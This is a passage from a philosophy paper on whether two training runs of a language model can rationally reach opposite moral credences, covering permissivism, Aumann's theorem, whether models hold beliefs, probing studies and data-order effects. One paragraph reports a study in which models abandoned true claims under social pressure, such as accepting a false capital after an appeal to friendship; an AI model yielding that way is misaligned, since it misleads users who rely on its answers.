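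But neither agent could rationally disbelieve the claim. The probability that the sale is not wrong is only 0.30, and the threshold is above 0.5 for anyone who minds errors more than she values truths. The exception is an agent who weighs truth and error equally and whose evidence gives the claim a probability of exactly 0.5, since she may either believe or disbelieve it. Pettigrew sees some reason to call that weighting irrational, because such an agent could believe both the claim and its negation. Jackson concludes more generally that belief and disbelief are both risky and only suspension is safe, so different attitudes to risk can lead one agent to believe or disbelieve a claim while another suspends judgment, but can't lead one to believe it while the other disbelieves it. She finds the same limit in Blake Roeber's argument from evidence that improves gradually. A driver approaching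 a road sign reaches a point where she may either believe that it says "Exit 31" or suspend judgment, but at no point may she believe that it says something else.

Kelly's argument also fails for credences. Nearly everyone who measures the accuracy of credences uses a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error. Under such a rule, expected accuracy calculated from a given probability is higher for that probability than for any other. If the corpus supports 0.55, the expected squared error of a credence x is 0.2475 + (x − 0.55)². This is 0.310 for Run A and 0.305 for Run B, compared with 0.2475 for a credence of 0.55. Caring more about truth or more about error does not change which credence has the highest expected accuracy.

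Pettigrew therefore brings in risk earlier, when an agent picks its hypothetical prior. Without any evidence, the agent has no probabilities to calculate expected accuracy with. It can instead consider how accurate a prior would be in the best case, the worst case and any cases between, and weight these by its attitude to risk. Pettigrew calls this rule the generalised Hurwicz criterion. With only two possibilities, an agent that gives the worst case at least as much weight as the best must start with a prior of 0.5. An agent that gives the best case a weight of 0.9 and the worst case 0.1 may start at either 0.9 or 0.1. Run A's prior of 0.5 and Run B's prior of 0.1 would then both be rational, and so would the credences they lead to.

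This result may prove too much. Run B's attitude to risk would equally have allowed a prior of 0.9, which the same corpus would have raised to 0.97. Run B would then have been nearly certain that the sale is wrong, whereas a prior of 0.1 leads to the verdict that it is permissible. Pettigrew describes a single agent's freedom as narrow, because with three possibilities and fixed weights there are at most six permissible priors, but even so few priors can lead to very different verdicts. Choosing between 0.9 and 0.1 without evidence also seems no more than a guess.

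Kopec allows more kinds of aim. For him, being epistemically rational means having the attitudes that best serve one's epistemic goals. Those goals may differ between agents, and some of these differences could lead to opposite beliefs. Willard-Kyle (2016), in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?*, defends extreme permissivism by arguing that people who share all their evidence can rationally hold opposite beliefs if they weigh the virtues of theories differently. Someone who prizes simplicity might hold that every promise binds until the other person releases you, while someone who cares more about fitting all the exceptions people make might hold that a promise binds only while somebody has an interest in it.

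The two runs have the same training objectives. In pretraining, both minimise the same measure of error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This is also a strictly proper scoring rule, though it scores predictions of text, not of moral truth. Post-training uses the same ratings for both. One model may still be more likely than the other to give a verdict on doubtful questions, and a developer could measure that. But this would explain only why one model answers and the other declines to.

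### Different questions

In *Resolutions Against Uniqueness*, Lota and Hlobil look for permissive cases among agents who share even more, namely their evidence, starting attitudes and epistemic standards. In their example, you are looking for your keys, a friend is looking for her wallet, and both items are on the table in front of you. You come to believe that your keys are on the table, and she comes to believe that her wallet is. Neither of you has made a mistake, though she has no belief about your keys.

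In Lota and Hlobil's model, a question divides all the possibilities into separate cells. An agent's explicit beliefs are its answers to the questions to which it is sensitive. Its implicit beliefs include everything that holds in every possibility its evidence leaves open. Two rational agents can therefore have the same implicit beliefs but different explicit ones. Lota and Hlobil stress that one agent will never explicitly believe a claim while the other explicitly believes its negation. They are willing to grant that the difference disappears if both agents are sensitive to the same questions, and anyone who asks both runs about the stamps has given them the same question.

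Their treatment of credences may allow more disagreement than this. They propose that agents with no access to their implicit credences set a cell to zero if the evidence rules out all of it, then rescale the others to add up to 1. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.4 that the sale is wrong, 0.1 that it is permissible because promises lapse at death, and 0.5 that it is permissible because nobody is harmed. If it then gets conclusive evidence against the last possibility, rescaling raises its credence that the sale is wrong from 0.4 to 0.8. A second model also starts at 0.4 but considers only whether the sale is wrong. The evidence does not rule out all of either cell, so this model stays at 0.4.

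The two models now give opposite verdicts on the same evidence. But the model at 0.4 has not adjusted for the loss of most of its reasons for calling the sale permissible, so it is hard to call that model fully rational. Two runs could plausibly differ in this way because networks may draw different distinctions. A user could check by listing the three possibilities in the prompt. If the models then agreed, their disagreement had come from the different distinctions they drew.

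### When nothing else decides

In *Permissivist Evidentialism*, Jackson rejects the assumption that something in the agent must settle what the evidence leaves open. In her view, only evidence bears on what it is rational to believe, and sometimes it permits more than one attitude. She describes such cases as ties without tiebreakers. They give a single agent what she calls epistemic options, and in her 2026 draft she argues that these are common and often include all three of belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment.

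Jackson argues partly from mixed evidence, such as conflicting reports on a quarterback. The last step of this argument needs the most defence. It infers that because the evidence points in no single direction, the agent has more than one rational option. But even if the evidence doesn't require belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment, all three could be irrational. Jackson replies that the agent would then have no way to be rational, contrary to the principle that one can do what one ought to do. If the three attitudes are equally good or equally bad, she sees no reason to call them all bad. Her reply works only if suspension is no better than the other two, and a defender of uniqueness will say that suspension exists for exactly these cases.

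Her other argument extends inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a parent uses to work out who ate the biscuits from an empty jar and a child's crumb-covered face. Explanations can be good in different ways, since one may be simpler and another may cover more facts. Jackson argues that if it can be rational to believe the single best explanation, then when two incompatible explanations are both very good and neither is better, it can be rational to believe either. For example, one explanation of why people condemn those who break promises to the dead might be that the dead can be wronged. Another might be that people want to live among others who keep their word even when nobody would find out. The first suggests that selling the stamps is wrong, while the second leaves more room for a sale that nobody notices.

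If two incompatible explanations are equally probable, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so an agent who believes one of them believes something that is no more likely to be true than false. With more rivals, the maximum is lower. In *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, Jackson and LaFore mention a dispute over whether the spikes and plates of *Stegosaurus* were for controlling its temperature, for defence or for recognising its own species. If exactly one of these explanations is right and they are equally probable, each has a probability of one third. Jackson could answer this objection by saying that good explanations need not have exact probabilities, so being equally good does not make them equally probable. But the argument from explanation then depends on the argument from mixed evidence.

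Of these proposals, Jackson's assumes the least about how the training runs differ. They can share the same method, aims and questions, because the corpus itself leaves the verdict open, and one run can rationally believe a claim that the other disbelieves. However, the proposal defends a choice among beliefs, not the exact credences of 0.80 and 0.31. It is also open to the objection that choosing one of several equally good beliefs is arbitrary. Jackson replies that appealing to standards only moves the arbitrariness to the choice of standards.

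### The standard examples

Permissivists often rely on examples of people who disagree on the same evidence, hoping that readers will find both rational. Ross (2021), in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, examines five such examples. Ross distinguishes ideal rationality, which involves no mistakes about what the evidence supports, from subideal rationality, which falls short of that but not by enough to count as irrational. Ross defends Uniqueness only as a claim about ideal rationality. Jurors who disagree may both be sensible without both being ideally rational, even if they somehow share all their evidence.

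The example closest to the two runs involves two initially identical agents who pop into existence, one on Earth and one on a duplicate of Earth. They have exactly the same experiences, but one comes to believe in a world of material objects, while the other decides that there are only minds and their ideas. Ross points out that if both are ideally rational, most long-standing disputes in philosophy are probably permissive too. Ross again replies that there is little pressure to call both of them more than subideally rational. This reply is less satisfying here than it is for jurors, because nobody has identified a mistake by either agent. Each of Ross's examples of subideal rationality includes a mistake or a distraction, such as trusting one expert too much or a fire that interrupts somebody's thinking.

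In another example, from Miriam Schoenfield, a religious believer learns that she would have become an atheist on the same evidence if she had grown up in a different community. As Ross notes, most people find this worrying, so it is not a straightforward counterexample. Schoenfield argues that the believer may keep her belief because rationality depends on standards as well as evidence, and a different upbringing would have given her different standards.

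Titelbaum and Kopec imagine ten people who share their evidence but reason about it in different ways. On every question, nine of them get the right answer and one gets it wrong. Nobody can predict who it will be, and in the long run each person is wrong 10% of the time. Ross objects that the example refutes uniqueness only if we assume that more than one of the ten ways of reasoning is ideally rational, which is what the two sides disagree about. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to any appeal to Schoenfield's standards. But the example still gives some reason to doubt uniqueness. If one of the ten were the ideally rational reasoner, her record would be no better than anyone else's, and it would be unclear what her ideal rationality was good for.

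Ross accepts only the last of the five examples, in which God promises to make it rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe that it will, and to keep it dry if you believe that it won't. Either belief would be justified once you had it. Ross therefore limits uniqueness to beliefs whose accuracy does not depend on whether anyone holds them. Uniqueness still applies to the stamp case, since Run A's belief that the sale is wrong does not make it wrong.

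Ross's objection means that permissivists need an independent reason to think that several standards are rational. Titelbaum's argument about predicates is one candidate, and Schoenfield offers another in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2023), a written debate among the three. She proposes that to call a credence rational is to express the view that it is a good way of being accurate. But hardly anyone has an exact credence, such as 0.53, that it will rain in Honolulu exactly 100 years from now, so hardly anyone expects one exact credence to be the most accurate. On plausible measures of accuracy, someone with a vague credence, such as the range from 0.4 to 0.7, will expect some other attitude to be at least as accurate as their own. Hardly anyone, therefore, is in a position to name one credence as the rational one.

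Horowitz and Dogramaci think that caring about accuracy favours their side, since to wonder what to think about a claim is to wonder how likely it is, and that question seems to have one answer. A forecaster who announced both a 40% and a 60% chance of showers would make no sense. Still, Schoenfield's argument fits a human judge of the two runs. If the judge's credence about the stamps covers the whole range from 0.3 to 0.8, accuracy gives no reason to rank either run above the other. But by Run A's exact credence of 0.80, Run B's 0.31 has lower expected accuracy. On Schoenfield's proposal, then, a judge with such a vague credence could call both runs rational, while a judge with Run A's credence could not.

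### Two agents or two histories of one agent

The finished models have different weights, so they look like two agents, and interpersonal permissivism would be enough to defend both. But if the new seed changes only the order of the data and not the starting weights, Run A and Run B are the same network until the first batch. In that case, they look more like two possible histories of one agent, much like Schoenfield's believer, who could have grown up elsewhere.

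This matters to philosophers who accept only the interpersonal view. *Permissiveness in Morality and Epistemology* notes that prominent theories of this kind, including Richard Jeffrey's and Schoenfield's, rule out intrapersonal cases. On these theories, a single agent with fixed evidence and standards has only one rational attitude.

Yet on these theories it is the standards that count, and not the number of agents. Schoenfield's believer is one person, but both of her possible lives can be rational because they would have given her different standards. The same goes for the runs. If they end up with different standards, an interpersonal permissivist can defend both, whether they are two agents or one. If they end up with the same standards, calling them two agents does not help, since the same evidence and the same standards permit only one credence. Both could then be rational only on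 a view like Jackson's, on which even the agent's whole situation can leave several attitudes open. (Dynamic permissivists would add that what is rational may also depend on how an agent has worked through its evidence.)

*In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (*Erkenntnis*, 2026) argues that the difference between interpersonal and intrapersonal permissivism is marginal, and that one can turn interpersonal permissive cases into intrapersonal ones. One of its arguments starts from reasonable disagreement between peers, and the other adapts the "small improvement" argument from rational choice theory. Suppose you have no preference between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea. If you valued the two exactly equally, a £10 discount on the mountains would decide the matter. Usually it doesn't, which suggests that you never valued them exactly equally and have no common scale for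 comparing them.

Theories can be hard to compare in the same way. Suppose that one theory of promising is simpler, another covers more cases, and neither seems better overall. If the second is then found to cover one more case, it may still not seem better than the first. A single thinker can be in this position. So if the lack of a common scale lets two people rationally accept different theories, it should also let one person rationally choose either.

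An interpersonal permissivist can reply that an agent's standards specify exactly how to weigh simplicity against coverage, so the agent's own situation always determines which verdict is rational. People seldom seem to have standards that detailed. A neural network computes definite probabilities for every prompt, which may make the reply look more plausible for networks, but it would do so whether or not anything in its way of reasoning settled how the two virtues compare.

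## The case that neither run has a belief to assess

Uniqueness and permissivism both assume that Run A and Run B have credences. If the two programs have only produced different words, there is no opinion for the corpus to support, and it makes no sense to ask how many opinions the corpus permits. Konigsberg defends roughly this position in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, starting from a theorem about when rational people can disagree.

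### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A person's posterior is their credence after taking their information into account. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Suppose two people regard every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and the other gets tails, so their credences that the next toss will land heads are 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they had each made several tosses without saying how many, one exchange might not be enough. Aumann's result implies that they would keep revising and announcing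 their credences until they matched.

If the posteriors are common knowledge, there is a set of possible situations, S, such that each person can always tell whether the actual situation is in S. S divides into the smaller sets that the first person can tell apart, and her posterior is q₁ in each of them, so the probability of the event given S is also q₁. The same reasoning for the second person shows that this probability is q₂. Both calculations use the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

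If Run A and Run B learned each other's credences and this became common knowledge, they could stay at 0.80 and 0.31 only if some condition of Aumann's theorem failed. A subjective Bayesian would say that they have different priors. The theorem can't show that having different priors is irrational, because it assumes a common prior. Aumann attributes the defence of that assumption to John Harsanyi, who argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Permissivists hold that the same information can rationally support different probabilities.

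### Why Konigsberg excludes language models

Konigsberg considers three explanations for why models give different answers. The models may have different priors, they may reason imperfectly because their computing resources are limited, or they may have no beliefs. Konigsberg accepts that the first two describe something real but considers the third fundamental.

A posterior is the probability that a claim about the world is true, whereas a language model outputs a probability distribution over strings of text. A model may write that there is a 70% chance of rain only because that sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt. Konigsberg adds that people revise their beliefs when they get new evidence, while a model computes each reply from scratch, using the text it is given. Beliefs also belong to a subject with a stake in the matter and a more or less coherent view of the world.

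On this basis, Konigsberg distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Two agents with a common prior P genuinely disagree about an event A if

P(A given Π₁(ω)) ≠ P(A given Π₂(ω))

where ω is the actual state of the world and Π₁(ω) and Π₂(ω) are what each agent has learned about it. Two models pseudo-disagree about an input x if

f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the processes by which they generate text. This covers two models with different output distributions, and also two different samples from a single distribution. Genuine disagreement tells each agent that the other has information she lacks. Pseudo-disagreement, for Konigsberg, provides information only about the models.

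Konigsberg notes that two models trained on the same corpus with different seeds, like Run A and Run B, will encode different probability distributions over outputs. The closest thing a model has to a prior is in its weights, and the corpus is only an input to the training that produces them.

### What the argument establishes

The remark about seeds makes the rest of the argument less necessary. If the two runs have different priors, or something like them, Aumann's theorem does not apply to them, just as it does not apply to two people with different priors. The runs' continued disagreement is then no sign that they lack beliefs.

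The definitions do not show that the runs lack beliefs. Ada and Ben, who read the same file on a painting, do not genuinely disagree by Konigsberg's definition, because they have the same information and different priors. Nobody would infer from this that they have no opinions about the painting. The definition excludes every disagreement on shared evidence, the only kind the uniqueness debate is about.

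Pseudo-disagreement is also a broad category. It includes sampling noise, and Konigsberg is right that a single sampled reply does not amount to a belief. But Run A and Run B differ in their stable verdicts, which sampling noise cannot explain.

That leaves the claim that the outputs are only text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply to a common version of it, that a language model knows nothing because it only predicts the next word. They object that this infers how a system achieves its goal from the goal itself. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and in the process humans came to track the truth about some things. Likewise, a network might track what is true because doing so helps it predict text, though whether it does is an empirical question.

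The objection about updating is also partly empirical. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests ordinary language models on sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes, each with hidden states that affect which symbol comes next. An ideal Bayesian observer would revise the probabilities of the hidden states after every symbol. The paper reports that simple linear probes could recover these changing probabilities from the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The probes did better than controls with shuffled or random probabilities. So a model with fixed weights can still keep something like a running posterior within one context. This task is very different from weighing sermons against contract law, but the result counts against the general claim that such models cannot update.

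Konigsberg anticipates an appeal to internal states and answers that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. This correctly shows that tracking alone is not enough for belief. Konigsberg also points out that what a model writes can differ from what it represents internally. But people sometimes lie or misreport their own reasons, and we then doubt what they say without denying that they have beliefs.

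Konigsberg's argument therefore shows that one sampled answer is not a belief, and that Aumann's theorem gives no reason to expect two models to agree. It does not show that models have no beliefs, because that would require an account of what a belief is.

### Belief as a stable pattern of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it acts rationally on them. Dispositionalists hold a similar view, and *AI Wellbeing* describes both as based on how an agent is disposed to act across a range of circumstances. On either account, it does not matter that a network produces its answers by predicting tokens.

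Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well this kind of prediction works. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and others about decisions or bets. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable, and they often needed a higher probability before acting when the same decision was framed as a bet.

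These results weaken Konigsberg's complaint that models contradict themselves when a question changes form. Researchers could run part of the same test on the stamp case. If Run A has a credence of 0.80 that the sale is wrong, it should also advise the woman against selling and rank the sale below keeping the collection. A bet would be harder to arrange, since nobody could settle it. Smolin and Wilder's three areas all concern facts that somebody can eventually check, so their results do not establish that models have equally stable moral credences.

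There is also some evidence that models' answers are unstable. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) put conversational pressure on eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. One model accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers told it that they and the model were friends and that friends trust each other. Some newer models held out longer, but models gave up each of the five tested claims in at least one conversation. The researchers conclude that these claims did not function as core beliefs, and leave open whether models have beliefs of other kinds. If an appeal to friendship made Run A call the sale permissible, it would be harder to credit Run A with a firm belief, though people also give way to friends.

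In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have dispositions to act. They are more confident that models have internal representations of the world.

### Belief as a representation that guides output

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that a claim and its negation get opposite ratings and rewording a claim doesn't change its rating. It should be uniform, working the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers. And the model should use it in producing its output. A thermometer does badly on these criteria because it cannot combine one claim with another.

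Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied these criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* and found that large models did well on accuracy and use and showed moderate coherence. Probes trained on varied data also found a direction for truth that was consistent across subjects. Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon are more sceptical. In the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), they argue that neither reading information out of a network nor intervening on it has uncovered the kind of representations that belief requires.

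This approach is hard to apply to the stamps because researchers can check accuracy only where they already know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims such as "humans have free will" from the test set for that reason. Researchers would have to find the representation on settled facts and then assume that it means the same thing on moral questions. That assumption is risky because "true" and "believed by most Westerners" largely coincide on settled facts, so a probe could pick up either. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences. A probe that gave 0.80 for Run A might be measuring how many people the network predicts would condemn the sale, rather than whether the sale is wrong.

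### Moral concepts inside models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for moral structure in the activations of seven base models and the post-trained version of each. The models had between 7 and 70 billion weights. The study started from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these foundations, the researchers used about 200 short scenarios to find a direction in the activations that distinguished it from other content. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

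In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the direction separated moral content from a control category of social conventions. The separation was sometimes slight, since the researchers report only that its score exceeded 0.55 in every combination, where chance gives 0.5. Adding a direction to the activations also changed how models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations, which include the post-trained models, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. Post-training changed this structure but did not create it. For example, it strengthened the care direction in one Llama model and weakened all five directions in one Qwen model.

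This is good evidence that models represent moral concepts and that these representations affect what they write, but weaker evidence that any model holds a moral view. A historian can recognise appeals to sanctity in a medieval sermon without thinking that anything is sacred. Steering shows that researchers can push a model towards endorsing loyalty, but not what the model was committed to beforehand. Since all seven base models had all five directions, Run A and Run B would probably have them too. Both could represent the promise as a matter of loyalty and still disagree about whether loyalty to a dead brother forbids the sale.

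### Whose belief it would be

A base model is unlikely to have a view about the stamps. It will probably continue the start of a vicar's letter with reasons to keep the collection together, and it may well continue the start of a stamp dealer's memoir with a sale. Both continuations can be good predictions. The model may represent what vicars and dealers tend to think without having a verdict of its own.

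Post-training makes the model respond more consistently as an assistant who answers questions. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat questions about representation as mainly about the underlying language model, and questions about dispositions to act as mainly about the chatbot built on it. The two verdicts in the example make most sense as the verdicts of two assistants.

Even an assistant may be too large a unit to hold a belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model in the abstract. Smolin and Wilder provide a way to measure how much a model's credence varies between conversations. They had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in those probabilities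 depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If Run A's credence stayed between 0.75 and 0.85 in a hundred separate conversations, it would be natural to ascribe that credence to the run. If it ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, each conversation might have a view while the run had none.

### Verdicts without a believer

The sceptics hold that neither run believes anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that the outputs have no literal meaning because meaning requires intentions that models lack. But Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how even new text might inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it. If so, "the sale is wrong" can state a moral claim even if the model that produced it has no opinion.

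One can then ask whether the corpus supports that claim to degree 0.80, just as one can ask whether measurements support the figure a calculator displays. Propositional Uniqueness is a thesis about what evidence justifies, and it does not require anyone to hold a belief. If the thesis is true, at least one of the two numbers differs from the degree to which the corpus supports the claim.

The question of rational belief also arises for a person who takes a model's advice. A thermometer has no beliefs, but someone who reads it can rationally believe that it is cold. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) makes a similar connection between chatbots and scientific instruments. Konigsberg would warn users against treating a model's answer as a second opinion from an equally informed colleague, but accepts that wide divergence between models can indicate that a question is difficult or badly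 posed.

Suppose the woman with the stamps consults Run A and becomes fairly confident that selling them would be wrong, while her cousin consults Run B and concludes that it would be permissible. Like Early and Late, who heard different weather forecasts, they have different evidence, so a defender of uniqueness can call both of them rational. But if they then share the models' answers and everything else they know about the matter, and still disagree, uniqueness implies that at least one of them is irrational, whether or not either model has beliefs.

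## Whether the two runs have the same evidence

The woman and her cousin can find out how their evidence differs by comparing notes. Run A and Run B should have exactly the same evidence, and unless they do, neither side of the uniqueness debate can learn much from them. A developer can confirm that both runs used identical files, but this doesn't establish whether the files are the runs' evidence or whether each run has retained everything in them.

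### Is the corpus the evidence?

We have so far assumed the simplest view of training, which is that a model learns from its corpus roughly as a person learns from books. On this view, which we call the corpus reading, the starting weights belong to an agent that has read nothing, each batch adds evidence, and the finished weights hold the agent's conclusions.

The alternative, the prompt reading, is that training builds a reasoner whose evidence is the text a user then gives it. Researchers who study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, often take this view. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes how training examples can convey a prior, which the prompt then updates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as "amortized" Bayesian inference, meaning that the model learns an inference rule once, during pretraining,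 and reuses it on every prompt. The model does not apply Bayes' theorem to an explicit prior, but its output approximates what the theorem would give. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests how different kinds of evidence in a prompt affect a model's confidence. Models were confident and accurate when the evidence was true and relevant. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence, although it should not lower a Bayesian reasoner's.

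The two runs have the same evidence whether we count the whole training corpus or only the prompt, which is a few sentences about a promise, a dead brother and some stamps. The prompt describes the case without evaluating it, so it explains very little of either verdict. If the prompt is the only evidence, then 0.80 and 0.31 are close to the credences that the two priors already gave to a case of this kind, and the whole disagreement lies in the priors. A subjective Bayesian can easily defend both runs. Someone who believes in a single correct prior has to say that some credence about the stamps is right before a model has read anything, and that the sermons and court rulings in the corpus only moved the runs towards or away from it.

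The prompt reading also makes it very easy for models to have the same evidence. If a third model trained only on the memoirs of stamp dealers got the question in the same words, it would have the same evidence as Run A and Run B, and their shared corpus would no longer matter. The prompt reading is hard to accept for ordinary facts. When a user asks for the capital of Mongolia, nothing in the prompt indicates that it is Ulaanbaatar, so the model would have no evidence for an answer that appears in its corpus thousands of times.

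One text can probably both provide evidence and shape how a model treats evidence. A sermon reports what a preacher thought, and it may also help to form a habit of treating preachers as authorities. Human schooling is mixed in the same way. But the corpus reading needs only the claim that a model's evidence includes the information it was trained on, which is weaker than claiming that training is perfect Bayesian reasoning. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained models can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but points out that it doesn't follow that gradient training is Bayesian updating over the weights.

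*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* notes that a model with no sensors has only reports of events, and that people do not report things in proportion to how often they happen. A corpus may contain a hundred letters from people troubled by a broken promise for every letter from someone who broke a promise and felt fine about it. Run A might treat the letters as a fair sample of moral opinion, while Run B corrects for untroubled people writing less often. The two runs would have the same letters and differ only in their priors.

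### Conditioning gives one answer in either order

The two runs got their documents in different orders. For an ideal Bayesian this makes no difference. Conditioning means replacing one's old credence in a claim H with one's credence in H given the new evidence. After two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, the result is

P(H given E₁ and E₂) = P(H and E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(E₁ and E₂)

and nothing on the right-hand side depends on which came first. In odds form, suppose an agent starts at even odds that the sale is wrong. A sermon is three times as probable if the sale is wrong as if it is not, and a court ruling is half as probable. The odds end at 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5 or 1 × ½ × 3 = 1.5, a credence of 0.60 both times.

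The calculation also works when the items overlap. If the corpus contains two reprints of the sermon, whichever arrives first multiplies the odds by 3, and the other multiplies them by 1 because it adds nothing. In *The Commutativity of Evidence*, Gardiner states the general principle that the order in which evidence arrives should not influence what it is reasonable to believe on the basis of that evidence.

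### Gradient descent need not

Training algorithms don't condition. They nudge weights, and a very small example shows why order can then matter. Take a model with a single weight, w, which is also its output. Each training example has a target, t, and each step moves the weight halfway towards it:

w ← w + 0.5(t − w)

Let a target of 1 stand for a text that calls such sales wrong, and 0 for a text that calls them permissible.

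| Starting weight | Order of targets | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, then 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0, then 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1, then 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the weight starts at 0, training on the same two texts leaves it at 0.25 or 0.5, depending on their order. The final weight is a quarter of the starting weight plus a quarter of the earlier target plus half of the later one, so the later text counts twice as much as the earlier one. A model that ends at 0.5 may have started at 0 and been trained on the texts in one order, or started at 1 and been trained on them in the other, and we can't tell which from the final weight. Identifying the starting weights with a prior and treating data order as a separate matter is therefore too simple, because changing either can have the same effect.

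This toy model has an easy cure. If it moves all the way to the first target, half of the way to the second and a third of the way to the third, it always ends at the plain average. Developers do usually shrink the steps as a run goes on. But a real network has billions of weights that depend on one another, and the direction in which a batch pushes them depends on where the previous batch left them. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the size of the effect for one small step on each of two sources of text, X and Y:

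weights after X then Y − weights after Y then X ≈ η²(H_Y g_X − H_X g_Y)

Here η is the step size, the gradient g is how steeply the error on a source rises as each weight changes, and the curvature H is how that gradient changes as the weights move. In the toy model, the error is ½(w − t)², so the gradient is w − t and the curvature is 1. If w starts at 0, with a target of 1 for X and 0 for Y, the formula gives 0.25 × (−1 − 0) = −0.25, which is exactly the gap between 0.25 and 0.5. Given the final weights of two language models, Sweeney could usually tell which order had produced which, but only after very short fine-tuning runs, and further training weakened the trace.

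If data order alone explains why one run's credence is 0.80 and the other's is 0.31, then at least one run did not reach its credence by conditioning a shared prior on the corpus. This gives some support to uniqueness, because the difference came from something other than the evidence. It doesn't show which credence is unreasonable, since faulty updating can still produce the right credence. On the prompt reading, there was no faulty updating, because training was only the process that produced the two reasoners.

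### Could a shuffled order be evidence about morality?

One might object that the two runs may have different evidence because their data came in a different order. The sermon came before the court ruling in Run A and after it in Run B.

But a fact is evidence for a claim only if its probability depends on whether the claim is true. Run A's seed fixes the order of its data, and a seed of 7 gives the same shuffle whether or not it is wrong to sell the stamps, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Information about the position of every document in its training would therefore give run A no reason to change its verdict. The same applies to information about which unrelated documents, such as an obituary and a recipe, the shuffle happened to put in the same sequence.

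If an editor had deliberately sorted the corpus so that the wisest moral writers came last, a document's position would be a clue to its worth. But a deliberate order can also harm particular skills without being evidence for anything. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such harm for a few points of English grammar.

In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, using 0.3% of the possible problems. One network got the problems in a new random order on every pass and answered 0.30% of test problems correctly after 5,000 passes. Two others got the same problems in an order that repeated on every pass, and both reached 99.5% within 659 passes. One of these two repeated orders was random. LeDoux concludes that the order conveyed information contained in no single example.

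So a random order can have a very large effect on what a network learns. Even there, the order was not evidence about which answers were correct, because it was chosen at random. It made a pattern across the examples easier to find. By LeDoux's own account, the effects of order largely cancel over time when the examples are reshuffled for each pass, so a language model trained in the ordinary way should get much less of this accidental help.

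A model may even keep a record of when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of questions about famous people in sequence, replacing the real names with made-up ones. A simple probe of the model's activations could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy. After 30 further passes through all six sets mixed together, its accuracy was still about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. If a developer trained a model on newspapers in date order, such a record could help the model determine which of two conflicting reports was more recent. This would not work if the newspapers were shuffled, because the record would then reflect only the shuffled order.

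### Whether order may matter anyway

Some philosophers think two people can rationally reach different beliefs because they received the same evidence in different orders. In *Dynamic Permissivism*, Podgorski gets this result by applying the rules of rationality to the activity of considering a question. Most epistemologists instead ask whether a belief fits the believer's total evidence at a given time. On Podgorski's account, a person who has just considered a question may form or reaffirm a belief only if the evidence she took into account supports it. But she need not reopen the question for each new piece of evidence, or search her whole memory each time, because that would leave her time for little else.

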